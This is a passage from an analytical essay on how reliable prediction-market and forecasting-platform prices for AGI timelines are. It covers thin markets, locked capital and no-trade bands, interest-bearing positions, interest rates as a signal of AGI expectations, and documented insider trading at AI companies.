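A professional's profit is limited by how much other traders are willing to lose. The 33-cent price in the example with nine enthusiasts depends on the professional ignoring how her own trades move the price. If she takes this into account, she makes the most money by pushing the price down only to 50 cents, which is 20 points above her own estimate. At that price, the enthusiasts spend a total of $360 on 720 YES contracts, and she spends $360 on the matching NO contracts. She expects to gain 20 cents on each, or $144 in total, before fees and without adjusting for the wait until the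 contracts pay out.

At that rate, a contract with $3,000 of open interest would be worth about $600 to her. To earn it, she would have to read the rules, form a view on AI progress and follow OpenAI's statements for years. If the enthusiasts had $9 million, the same work could earn a professional with enough capital $1.44 million. It makes sense to work on the larger contract and leave the small one mispriced.

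Many successful traders don't bet on outcomes in this way. Akey and colleagues found that winners tend to post limit orders, which are offers to buy or sell at a stated price, while losers tend to accept existing offers. A trader who posts offers on both sides can earn the difference between the two prices without having an opinion on the event. On Kalshi, Crane and Strumpf found that 92% of the volume from traders with more than 5,000 trades came from people with substantial positions on both sides. Among traders with more than 100 trades, those who stuck to one side still leaned slightly towards the politics of their home areas.

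Market making depends on a steady flow of other people's trades. Polymarket's AGI contract had $78,000 in trades, so a market maker who took part in every one and kept 2 cents per dollar would have earned less than $1,600.

The best available test of accuracy in small contracts comes from Kalshi's 2024 contracts on 24 House districts, which drew $236,000 in total, about $10,000 each. Crane and Strumpf found that over the six days these contracts traded before the election, the polling site FiveThirtyEight was more accurate, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi did better in only four districts, and a trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have made 58 cents per dollar staked. In the Senate contracts, which drew about $530,000 each on average, Kalshi was slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight.

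The contrast fits the idea that profit-seekers correct prices only where they can make enough money. But the House contracts were new as well as small, and Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that they can't tell whether the result reflects thin trading or a bad week. It's also unclear which group an AGI contract resembles. Polymarket's AGI contract has about eight times the volume of the average House contract and about a seventh of the volume of the average Senate contract.

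A better market design can make up for some of this. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) used more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions to compare an ordinary market, where traders must find each other, with one run by an automated market-maker, a program that always quotes a price at which anyone can trade. The automated version was more accurate, especially on questions with few traders. A person who disagrees with the price can correct it straight away, and whoever funds the program effectively pays for the correction. Manifold uses an automated market-maker, but Kalshi and Polymarket match traders with each other, so their AGI contracts lack this advantage.

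### Enthusiasm, hedging and publicity

When professionals stay away, other reasons for trading influence the price more. The most obvious is that people enjoy betting on things they care about. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a market in which everyone trades for fun, and find that the price can still be sensible as long as people look for the cheapest bet. If more people want to bet on one side for its own sake, as Red Sox fans might, the price stays sensible only if enough other traders take the opposite side.

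PredictIt, an American political market, kept large traders out by limiting each trader to $850 per contract, and in 2016 registered Republicans there put 58% of their presidential shares on Trump while registered Democrats put 36%, according to Crane and Strumpf. A position limit differs from a small contract, but both leave little room for large traders to offset everyone else's preferences.

The direction of this bias is uncertain for AGI. People who follow AI closely enough to bet on it years ahead may lean towards early dates, but committed sceptics may also bet because they would enjoy being proved right.

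Some traders return to the same type of bet. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe identified the tenth of accounts with the strongest past tendency to buy contracts priced below 10 cents. These accounts made 26.6% of such purchases the following month, but earned about the same return as other buyers of cheap contracts. So different contracts can attract different traders who are no worse at judging prices.

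Buyers of these cheap contracts lost 19 cents per dollar overall, as one would expect if people overpay for unlikely outcomes. This figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8 cents. When Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe grouped related contracts and gave each event equal weight, the loss became a gain of 4 cents per dollar. These results are not good evidence that buyers of early AGI dates generally overpay.

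Hedging is buying a contract as insurance, and it can push the price above or below the probability traders believe. Suppose a translator thinks AGI is 30% likely and expects to lose work if it arrives, which would make a dollar worth one and a half times as much to her. She would pay up to 39 cents for YES, because 0.45/(0.45 + 0.70) is 0.39. Someone who also thinks AGI is 30% likely but expects it to make him rich would value the contract below 30 cents. Wolfers and Zitzewitz rule out this motive by assuming that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, which is reasonable for a football game but much less so for AGI. A contract with a few thousand dollars in it can't insure anyone's salary, so hedging is probably a minor influence for now.

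Publicity may matter more, because news sites quote AGI prices and a small contract is cheap to move, as the single bet on Manifold's OpenAI question showed. Large contracts are much harder to move. Before the 2024 election, one trader reportedly bet more than $30 million on Trump at Polymarket. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged only 2.4 points above Kalshi's in the final month, and Crane and Strumpf do not try to estimate how much of that gap the trader caused. A person promoting an AI company, or warning about one, could presumably move an AGI price much further for a few thousand dollars, and the change could last if nobody finds it worthwhile to trade against them.

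### When the same people answer both kinds of question

The first premise applies less to Metaculus and Manifold, where many of the same people answer both short-dated and long-dated questions. A forecaster can predict a benchmark score this year and the chance of AGI by 2040 in the same sitting. Metaculus also removes professionals' main reason for avoiding long-dated questions, because neither kind offers a profit there.

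How far this weakens the premise depends on what share of the AGI forecast comes from people with a record on short-dated AI questions. Suppose 100 regular forecasters have good short-dated records, and all of them answer the AGI question, with an average of 30%. A well-known question also attracts visitors, so suppose 300 people who rarely forecast anything else answer 60%. Every regular has answered both kinds of question, but a simple average of the AGI forecasts is 52.5%, much closer to the visitors' view. The platforms could calculate the share of the forecast that comes from regulars using their account histories, and it could well differ between a popular AGI question and an obscure one.

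Manifold has an advantage here because people who do well on short-dated questions build up larger balances and can then bet more on AGI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs may predict better than a simple average if accurate people become wealthier over time. Short-term accuracy can therefore directly affect long-dated prices, but only if successful traders choose to bet on long-dated questions, and they may prefer ones that pay out sooner.

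The reply that the same people forecast both short-dated and long-dated questions is therefore strongest for forecasts a decade or more ahead on these two sites, and weakest for the real-money contracts. If most of the people behind a 2040 forecast have good records on short-dated questions, a difference in forecasters can't be the reason to doubt it.

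## Locked capital and discounting in long-dated prices

Long-dated prices could stay wrong even if skilled traders notice the error. To correct a price, a trader has to buy one side of the contract, and her money then stays there until the contract settles or someone buys her position. A ten-cent profit that would be attractive next month is a poor return if it takes ten years, so she may leave the price alone.

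### Betting against the Second Coming

For months in 2025, NO traded at around 96 cents in Polymarket's contract "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) attributes the discount to locked capital, which is a more plausible explanation than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A trader who put $1,000 into NO at that price would earn about 4.2%, but only after locking up the money for most of the year. So traders could be certain that NO would win and still refuse to pay more than 96 cents for it. According to Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026), people placed some $3.3 million on the contract over the year, most of it on NO.

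It's less obvious why anyone bought YES. Protos' *Why Polymarket users are betting that Jesus Christ will return* reports that Eric Neyman, an AI alignment researcher, ruled out religious zeal, jokes and hopes of a mistaken resolution. His friend Jesse Richardson, who trades on Polymarket, suggested that YES buyers were betting that other traders would need cash. Neyman's post *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* describes a precedent from late October 2024, when YES on Kamala Harris winning Kentucky cost 0.3 cents. On election day it cost about 1.5 cents, because NO holders wanted their money back to bet on other races. Neyman puts her chance of winning the state at 0.1%.

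A comment under *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* objects that this couldn't happen if borrowing were cheap enough, since a NO holder could borrow from a bank against the nearly guaranteed payout. That is right in principle, but in practice the price of a near-impossible event rose fivefold within days without any news about it.

### Why one equation cannot price both sides

Gebele and Matthes write the price of a contract as

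price = probability × D

where D is the discount factor, the value today of $1 paid for certain at settlement. It covers the return that the money could have earned elsewhere, as well as the risk that the venue fails to pay. For NO in the Jesus contract, the probability is about 1 and D is about 0.96.

The equation can't hold for YES and NO at the same time. Suppose an event is 44% likely and D is 0.68, roughly what a 4% annual return implies over ten years. The equation gives 30 cents for YES and 38 cents for NO, or 68 cents for the pair. But one YES and one NO together always pay $1, and on Polymarket a trader can merge the pair into a dollar without waiting for settlement. Anyone could buy pairs for 68 cents and merge them at a profit, and this buying would push the two prices up until they added up to $1.

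At least one side therefore has to cost more than its discounted value. In the Jesus contract that side was YES, which cost 4 cents and was worth almost nothing. The equation works well for the expensive side of a near-certain contract because nearly all the money is on that side, and Gebele and Matthes estimate D from such contracts. For a contract priced near the middle, the equation gives a range of prices at which a trader does nothing, rather than a single price.

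### The no-trade band

Take a trader who thinks an event has probability p. YES pays her $1 with probability p, so it is worth pD to her today, and she buys it if it costs less than that. NO is worth (1 − p)D. If YES trades at P, then NO costs 1 − P, so she buys NO if

1 − P < (1 − p)D, which is the same as P > 1 − (1 − p)D

She gains nothing by buying either side at prices between pD and 1 − (1 − p)D. This no-trade band is 1 − D wide, whatever she believes. Risk aversion makes her buy less when the price is outside the band, but it doesn't move the edges, because the first few contracts add almost no risk to her finances.

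If a trader's money could earn an annual return r elsewhere and the contract pays annual interest i, then over T years D = ((1 + i)/(1 + r))^T. The table shows the bands for a trader who thinks the event is 30% likely.

| Wait | Return elsewhere | Interest on the position | D | Buys YES below | Buys NO above | Gap in beliefs needed for a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% | none | 0.96 | 29 cents | 33 cents | 4 points |
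| 10 years | 4% | none | 0.68 | 20 cents | 53 cents | 48 points |
| 10 years | 4% | 3% | 0.91 | 27 cents | 36 cents | 10 points |
| 10 years | 10% | 3% | 0.52 | 16 cents | 64 cents | 93 points |

The last column shows how far apart two people's beliefs must be before they will bet against each other. Together they put up $1, which would grow to $1.48 in ten years at 4%. If the YES buyer puts the probability of YES at q and the NO buyer puts it at p, the payouts they expect add up to 1 + (q − p) dollars. If the contract pays no interest, this exceeds $1.48 only when they disagree by more than 48 points. The enthusiasts at 70% and the professional at 30% in the earlier example differ by 40 points, so they would not trade. Beyond about 18 years, even a person certain of YES and a person certain of NO would not trade, because at least one of them would do better by keeping their money elsewhere.

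*Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* assesses Long Bets, a site where people bet real money on long-term social and technological events and the winnings can go to charity. It ranks the available bets by expected value after allowing for what the stake would have earned in a stock index, and concludes that the site is dysfunctional as a prediction market.

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, derive the same band in reverse, by fixing the price and working out who stays out of the market. If a ten-year contract that pays no interest is priced at 50 cents, and 4% is available elsewhere, everyone who thinks the event is between 26% and 74% likely stays out. Only people with fairly extreme views trade, and the price balances the money they bet on each side.

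The band also explains why pricing errors should be towards 50 cents. A trader who thinks an event is 5% likely, again over ten years without interest, buys YES below 3 cents but doesn't buy NO until YES costs 36 cents. So the price of an unlikely event can rise far above its probability without anyone gaining from correcting it, but it can't fall far below. For a likely event the reverse is true. The result is a favourite-longshot bias, in which prices are too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones.

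Betting against an unlikely event takes a lot of capital. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) points out that when YES costs 2 cents, a NO buyer puts up about 50 times as much per contract as a YES buyer. The post, written by a developer of a play-money market, describes the NO buyer as usually a sharp, wealthy trader and the YES buyer, in a contract about aliens, as an eccentric believer.

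A long-dated price can still be right, because the band is only the range in which errors can persist. The Kalshi price on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 is 44 cents, which is close enough to the middle that the lean towards 50 cents hardly matters. That lean would matter more for a price of 5 cents on a very early date.

### Which venues pay interest

The obvious remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, according to Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026). In February 2026, Kalshi paid 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Polymarket pays only on selected long-running contracts, according to Gebele and Matthes. Interactive Brokers, a brokerage that also lists event contracts, paid half a percentage point less than the US central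 bank's main interest rate in 2024.

*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* suggests that this is probably not enough, estimating that a trader at Interactive Brokers still needs an edge of about 20% over ten years to match traditional investments. A shortfall of half a percentage point a year compounds to only about 5% over ten years, so the 20% figure must assume that traditional investments earn nearly two points a year more than the position.

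All three venues pay interest on the current market value of a position rather than on what the trader paid for it. In Maresca's example, a trader buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price falls to 25 cents. She now earns interest on $250, although she put in $500. But if she spends the interest on more of the same contract, the number of contracts she holds grows by the same percentage each year whatever the price, as the formula for D assumes.

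For existing AGI contracts, interest removes most of the problem, at least for a trader whose alternative is government debt. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 had about 3.7 years to run. With 3.25% interest and 4% available elsewhere, D is 0.97, and a trader who puts the probability at 44% has a band from 43 to just over 45 cents. The gap between buying and selling prices on a thinly traded contract could easily be wider than that.

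The band is much wider for a trader who would otherwise buy shares. If she expects them to return 10% a year, it runs from 35 to 56 cents. Suppose she is confident that the true probability is 30%, not the market's 44%. NO costs 56 cents and would pay 70 cents on average, a return of about 9.7% a year including interest. She would be taking a 30% risk of losing her whole stake to earn slightly less than she expects from shares. The bet is also riskier than a diversified portfolio, so she has even less reason to correct the price than the two returns suggest.

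The venue may also fail before the contract pays out. Page and Clemen's data came from Intrade, then a leading prediction market, which stopped trading in 2013, the year their article appeared. A 3% chance each year that a venue fails and its customers lose their money would almost exactly cancel 3% interest. The ten-year band for a 30% belief would go back to about 20 to 53 cents.

A trader who holds both YES and NO in an eligible contract earns Polymarket's 4% reward with no exposure to the event. Gebele and Matthes point out that this trader might then demand a higher return before putting money into contracts that don't pay the reward, but they have not clearly seen this in recent data.

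Venues can also free some of the capital instead of paying traders for locking it up. For some questions with several mutually exclusive answers, Polymarket lets traders convert a set of NO contracts into cash plus YES contracts on the other answers. Suppose the possible answers for the arrival of AGI are 2027, 2028, 2029 and "later or never". A trader who rules out all three years buys NO on each. At most one of those years can be right, so the three contracts will pay at least $2, and $3 if the answer is "later or never". She can exchange them for $2 in cash and one YES on "later or never". If each NO costs 90 cents, she spends $2.70 and gets $2 back, so only 70 cents stays locked up.

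Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts with this feature trade closer to $1 than those without it, and that the gap is smaller still for events with more linked answers. Kalshi's AGI contracts instead use cumulative deadlines, such as before 2028 and before 2030, which are not mutually exclusive. A question about the year AGI arrives would suit this design better.

### How calibration changes with the horizon

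Page and Clemen tested their model on 512,612 Intrade transactions in 1,787 markets on sport, politics and other events. To stop the biggest markets from dominating, they sampled ten prices from each group of related markets. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. In politics the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger for prices more than 100 days from expiry.

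The direction of the error is what their model predicts, but its size is hard to explain by locked capital alone. A trader who pays 80 cents for a contract worth 87.4 cents gains about 9%. The average market in the sample lasted 205 days, over which a 4% annual return comes to just over 2%. Traders would have to demand a return of about 17% a year to leave the whole error uncorrected. Some people may be that impatient, and Page and Clemen find that only traders with fairly low discount rates could have profited from the errors. But other causes probably contributed, since their model doesn't explain why the bias was so much larger in politics.

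More recent data show a similar pattern. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate a calibration slope b from

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

where the log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). With a at zero, a slope of 1 means good calibration, and a slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 cents. Averaged over Kalshi's subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed to 1.32 more than a month before. At a slope of 1.32, an 80-cent price corresponds to a probability of 86%, and a 15-cent price to 9%. A 44-cent price corresponds to 42%, so even if the correction applied to Kalshi's price for AGI before 2030, it would change little.

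Le's breakdown by subject is hard to explain by waiting alone. Beyond a month, the slope was 1.74 for sport and 1.73 for politics, but 1.20 for finance and 0.96 for entertainment. Locking up a dollar for two months costs the same whatever the question is about. Political prices also had a slope of 1.34 in the last hour, when traders had no reason to worry about lost interest. None of Le's six categories covers technology, so it's unclear which slope AI contracts would have.

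Weather contracts also show that calibration can change with time for reasons unrelated to locked capital. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found that in contracts on daily maximum temperatures in ten cities, prices between 75 and 95 cents were about 10 points too high six hours before the day's peak. This error runs opposite to the usual favorite–longshot bias, and locking up capital for six hours costs almost nothing. Le found similar overconfidence in Kalshi's weather contracts near their close.

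Gebele and Matthes tried to measure how much of the pattern comes from discounting. They took Polymarket contracts in which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven consecutive days. They estimated D at each horizon from the highest prices in this group, assuming almost no real doubt remained about those contracts. Among 4,273 near-certain markets, the average gap between payout and price grew by about 1.7 cents for every extra hundred days to settlement. Adjusting the prices for D removed between 48% and 88% of this growth, depending on how strictly they chose the highest prices. The result held when they estimated D from one set of events and applied it to others.

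This is good evidence that discounting affects near-certain prices, but the percentages may be too high. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that their estimate counts any remaining doubt about the contracts as discounting. They also dropped contracts whose prices later reversed sharply, which removed many of the cases where the doubt proved justified.

Discounting also explains very little of the general loss of accuracy at longer horizons. In Gebele and Matthes's data, the Brier score worsened from 0.03 within 30 days of settlement to 0.11 beyond 180 days. Adjusting for D improved the score beyond 180 days by only 0.6%. Distant events are harder to predict mostly because more can still happen.

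Maresca's experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the information the same whether the wait is four days or two years. Ten traders, all played by the language model GPT-5.2, each received $10,000 and a private sample of 200 draws from an event's true probability, which was 5% or 95%. They traded for ten rounds and could put their remaining cash in a safe asset or a stock-like one. For each wait, Maresca ran 100 sessions with 4% interest on positions and 100 without.

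Without interest, lengthening the wait to two years increased the average error of the final price by 0.72 percentage points, from about 2.0 to 2.8. A theoretical model that Maresca adapted to the experiment had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the increase, leaving 0.12 points. This estimate is imprecise, and interest may have removed anywhere from a small part of the increase to all of it. Interest had a much clearer effect on participation. Without it, traders held 75% of their wealth in the market when the wait was four days and 17% when it was two years. Interest raised the two-year figure to 62%.

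The small effect on prices may not carry over to AGI contracts. Every simulated trader had a good private estimate and wanted to maximise wealth, so no one had to correct the errors of enthusiasts. Maresca also left out the most cautious traders after pilot runs because they rarely entered the market. If most of the informed money leaves a market like this one, the few informed traders who stay can still set a sensible price, but losing that money might change the price a great deal in a market full of enthusiasts.

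None of these samples comes near ten years. Page and Clemen's longest market lasted 649 days. Le's longest category covers anything over a month, and Gebele and Matthes's covers anything over 180 days. Maresca's two years were simulated. Kalshi's trades in Le's data begin in July 2021, so no ten-year contract there can have run its full term.

Extrapolating is risky too. When Maresca extended Page and Clemen's fitted curve to two years, it implied errors of more than 30 points for events with true probabilities of 5% and 95%, which he calls implausibly large. Estimates of the error for a two-year wait at these probabilities therefore range from under one point to over 30.

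### What a dollar is worth after AGI

We have assumed so far that a dollar at settlement is worth the same whichever side wins. That is reasonable for an election contract, but AGI might change what money is worth or leave nobody to collect it. If a contract on AI causing human extinction resolves YES, nobody can spend the winnings, so a trader who cares only about the payout would pay nothing for YES. According to *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets*, a Manifold market once priced the chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 at 30%. That price did not reflect traders' estimates of what they would collect.

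In less extreme cases, the effect depends on how much a dollar is worth to the trader if AGI arrives, relative to a dollar if it doesn't. Call this ratio m. A trader with belief p then acts as if the probability were

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The same calculation applies to someone who expects AGI to make almost everything cheap and almost everyone rich. The translator who buys YES as insurance had an m of 1.5, but this person might set m at 0.5, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person. If she believes that AGI within ten years is 30% likely, she acts as if it were 18% likely. With 3% interest and 4% available elsewhere, she buys YES only when it trades below 16 cents, and she buys NO when YES trades above 25 cents. A market full of people like her would price YES well below the 30% probability they all believe.

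The direction isn't certain, though. People without savings might value a dollar more if AGI destroys the market for human labour, and so might investors who expect very high returns on capital after AGI arrives. And m also has to include the chance that the exchange, the courts and the currency still work well enough for the winner to be paid. That chance is small for a contract on AI takeover and close to 1 for a contract on AI passing a set of exams.

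This problem matters less for the real-money contracts on offer, which pay out on an announcement. A trader who wins because OpenAI issues a press release can presumably spend the dollar as usual. The problem would be much more serious for a contract that paid only when AI systems could do nearly all human work. Such a contract is closer to what most people want a long-dated AGI price to measure.

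### What interest rates imply about AGI

Expectations about AGI should also affect the much larger market for borrowing and lending. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation, would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be either much richer or dead in ten years. In both cases they would save less and borrow more, which would raise rates.

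The standard growth model behind the argument gives the real rate as roughly

r = ρ + γg + x

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and x is the annual risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. A 5% annual risk of extinction would add about 5 points.

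When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were writing, thirty-year US government bonds paid less than 2% a year above inflation. They concluded that either investors didn't expect transformative AI within the next 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong. If it was wrong, people with short timelines could profit by betting that rates would rise, or could borrow cheaply and spend the money now.

The same reasoning gives a rough check on the AGI contracts. Kalshi's prices implied an annual hazard of about 13% that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2027 to 2029. If the announcement meant that an extra dollar would lose half its value to the average saver, that hazard would add about 6.5 points to real rates. Maresca puts the recent yield on short-term US government debt at only about 4% before subtracting inflation. So bond investors and Kalshi traders can both be right only if the announcement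 doesn't mean economic transformation, which is a good reason not to treat Kalshi's 44% as the probability of AGI that would transform the economy.

The main objection to using interest rates is that bond prices reflect AGI only if investors with a lot of money have thought about it and acted on their views. A small group of people who expect AGI soon can't borrow enough against their houses to move a market that large. If they bet on rising rates instead, they profit only when other investors come to agree with them. If AGI arrives suddenly, that might happen just before money stops mattering much, or after.

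Chow, Halperin and Mazlish can reply that other investors would probably notice years of dramatic progress before the end, and that rates would rise when they did. Whether they are right depends on how gradually AGI arrives. The bond market avoids the problem of locked capital because bonds pay interest and are easy to sell. But the same doubt about what winnings will be worth applies to bonds, and real rates also move for reasons unrelated to AI, such as government borrowing. Low rates are some evidence that investors do not widely expect imminent transformation, but much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive.

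### Forecasts with no capital to lock up

One objection to the whole premise is that forecasts on Metaculus don't tie up money. Metaculus therefore doesn't have a no-trade band, the range of prices at which trading on a belief earns less than holding a bond.

The reply is correct for Metaculus but only partly correct for Manifold. Manifold users can't move play money into bonds, but what they stake on a 2036 question can't be used on questions that settle next week, where a good trader can earn high returns. For a long time, Manifold reduced this problem by lending users part of what they had staked.

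Locked capital would matter most for a real-money contract on AGI ten years ahead that pays no interest on traders' stakes, but none of the big venues lists one. The interest traders would forgo may well be part of the reason nobody has built a serious market for 2036 or 2040. If so, the main effect of locked capital has been to leave those dates without a real-money price.

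## Inside information in short-dated AI markets

Many short-dated AI questions can be traded on inside information, meaning non-public knowledge of an outcome or of a decision that will settle it. Staff at an AI company know its planned launch dates and see its benchmark scores before the public does. A trader who knows that OpenAI will release a model tomorrow can buy YES at 30 cents tonight and collect a dollar within days, so locked capital doesn't deter her. If insiders trade on what they know, prices become more accurate without any forecasting.

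The third premise is that part of the accuracy on short-dated questions comes from trades like these. That part can't carry over to a contract on AGI in 2035, because nobody knows the outcome yet. Some insiders have fairly clearly traded on AI companies, but it's much less clear how much their trades have improved accuracy.

### How an insider moves a price

Suppose traders are offering 1,000 YES contracts at each of 30, 40, 60 and 80 cents. An insider who is certain of YES gains by taking all four offers. She pays $2,100 and later collects $4,000. Anyone else who wants YES now has to pay more than 80 cents. Sellers who return with offers at 30 cents will lose money to her again, so they soon learn to ask for more.

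Other traders may also copy her, since Polymarket's trades are visible on a public blockchain. *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, by the anti-corruption research group ACDC, looked at markets on major military events. Accounts that fitted a profile of likely insiders bet first, and large traders and automated accounts followed. The followers took most of the total profit, so a modest informed bet can set off much larger bets by others.

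Sometimes the price barely moves. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) describes a trader who bet that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela. The trader risked $38,533 at an average price of 7.4 cents and made about $485,000, apparently without moving the price much. An insider wants to buy cheaply, so a profit that large suggests the price stayed too low while the trader was buying.

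Insiders should improve prices mostly in the last days before an event. Three months before a launch, the company may not have chosen a date or may still change it. More people learn the date as it approaches, and a late bet leaves less time for plans to change. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of at least $2,500 at prices of 35 cents or less. Only 14% of these bets won overall, but 52% won in military markets, where winning bets surged in the final twelve hours. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes an account that placed its first bet in a contract on a US strike on Iran 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

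### Why the scoring date matters

Suppose a contract on a model release trades at 30% three months before its deadline and 95% on the last day, and the release happens. The Brier score is (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49 at three months and (1 − 0.95)² = 0.0025 on the last day. A venue that scores final prices would report a nearly perfect forecast, although someone preparing for the release three months ahead had only the 30% price to plan with.

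A single contract exaggerates the difference, because 30% may have been a sensible price at the time. If 100 contracts are priced at 30% three months before they close, and 30 of them end in YES, their average score at that point is 0.21. If 28 of them trade at 95% on the last day and the other 72 at 5%, and these prices are also well calibrated, the average score is about 0.05. The venue is well calibrated on both dates, but its last-day score is more than four times better.

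This improvement could happen without any insider trading, because executives drop hints, outside testers talk, and a launch becomes less likely as the deadline approaches without one. City AM reports that prediction markets were right about 78% of company earnings outcomes one day before the announcement, while Wall Street analysts were right about 62%. By then the quarter is over and finance staff have probably seen the results, so insiders could have contributed to the markets' accuracy. But if they had traded freely, the markets would probably have done much better than 78%.

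### Documented cases at AI companies

In the best-established case of inside information in an AI market, OpenAI fired an employee who, according to its applications chief, Fidji Simo, had used confidential company information in connection with prediction markets. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, relaying a Wired report, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. We therefore know that OpenAI found a breach of its rules, but not whether the trades moved a price.

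In May 2026, US prosecutors accused Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, of trading on Google's unpublished list of the most popular searches of 2025. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that he risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US prediction markets, filed a civil complaint the same day, according to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

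OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026) reports that one of his alleged bets was that the singer D4vd would be the most-searched person, an outcome most traders gave almost no chance. These questions were about an AI company's data rather than progress in AI, but they resemble questions about unpublished benchmark scores because a company had the answer on its computers while outsiders were guessing.

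Other cases are only suspected. Hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts placed more than $309,000 in bets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). The analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events in 60 accounts. Mitts and Ofir also list the browser launch among their suspected cases. The timing is odd, but we can't tell from trading records who owned the accounts or what they knew. One person might own several accounts, and some owners might have copied others.

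Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted insiders as a source of "signal". Kalshi has since tightened its compliance rules and reported suspicious trading to the regulator, according to Tech Times. If enforcement drives insiders away, last-day prices may become less accurate even on new short-dated questions.

### How much accuracy insiders add

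Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues provide the most useful estimate of insider activity. Their study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts attributes most of the site's accuracy to a skilled minority. Macey and Enriques report that the study's June 2026 version identified 967 accounts as likely insiders. These accounted for 0.2% of trading volume and 1.3% of profits, and were active in 6% of markets. The skilled traders traded in an average of 78 markets each, far too many for inside knowledge of one company to explain their success.

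Insiders influence prices more than their share of volume suggests, because each dollar they trade moves prices more. An earlier version of the study flagged 1,950 accounts and found that they moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, according to Stephanie in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds*. At twelve times the impact, 0.2% of the volume would move prices about as much as 2.4% from skilled traders, which is a small contribution across the whole site. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two versions of the study.

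Insiders' contribution could be much larger in AI contracts, because the site-wide figure includes sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, where few people can know the result in advance. The study could also miss insiders who don't open an account days before an event and abandon it afterwards. Spagnuolo's alleged account was about 17 months old when the trades in the complaint began.

Mitts and Ofir report much bigger numbers. They flagged 210,718 suspicious account-market pairs, of which 69.9% made money, and estimated the anomalous profit at about $143 million. Macey and Enriques point out that the flagged traders ended up on the winning side 75.0% of the time, only slightly more often than the 74.4% implied by the prices they paid.

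The pairings with the highest suspicion scores did $171.8 million better in total than their prices implied, while the rest did $52.8 million worse. This is better evidence of an informational advantage, but profitability was one of the five signals behind the suspicion score, so the highest scorers were bound to look somewhat profitable. Profits are also a poor measure of how much insiders improve a price's accuracy, because an insider profits most when the price is slow to react.

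Nechepurenko (2026) tried to measure how far prices move before the news in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*. If a contract opens at 30 cents, reaches 65 cents just before the public learns of the event and then pays $1, half of the 70-cent rise came early. Insiders contributed at most that half, because good guesses from public clues can also move the price early.

Nechepurenko started with 12,708 markets in areas where insiders were plausible, including company announcements, but could compute the measure for only 88. All but 12 of those results were too sensitive to the exact time chosen for the news. The typical result was negative, meaning the price had moved away from the eventual outcome.

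Deadlines can produce this pattern even when traders are right. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being released each week for 13 weeks. The correct price for a release by the deadline starts at 49 cents and falls to 5 cents at the start of the last week. If the model is released that week, the measure is (5 − 49)/(100 − 49), or about −0.86. Correcting for this effect brought the measure close to zero for one group of recent regulatory contracts and moved it from −0.55 to −0.34 for a group that included company announcements, but it stayed below −0.8 for another regulatory group. These results show no sign of widespread leakage, though the sample is far too small to rule it out.

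### Testing the premise

A better test would score all contracts at the same lead times, such as 90, 30, 7 and 1 days before the deadline. It would then compare questions that insiders could have answered, such as a launch date, with questions that nobody could, such as the result of a maths contest that hasn't taken place. Some questions, such as those about leaderboards, are harder to classify because staff at one laboratory may know their own model's score but not what a rival will release next week.

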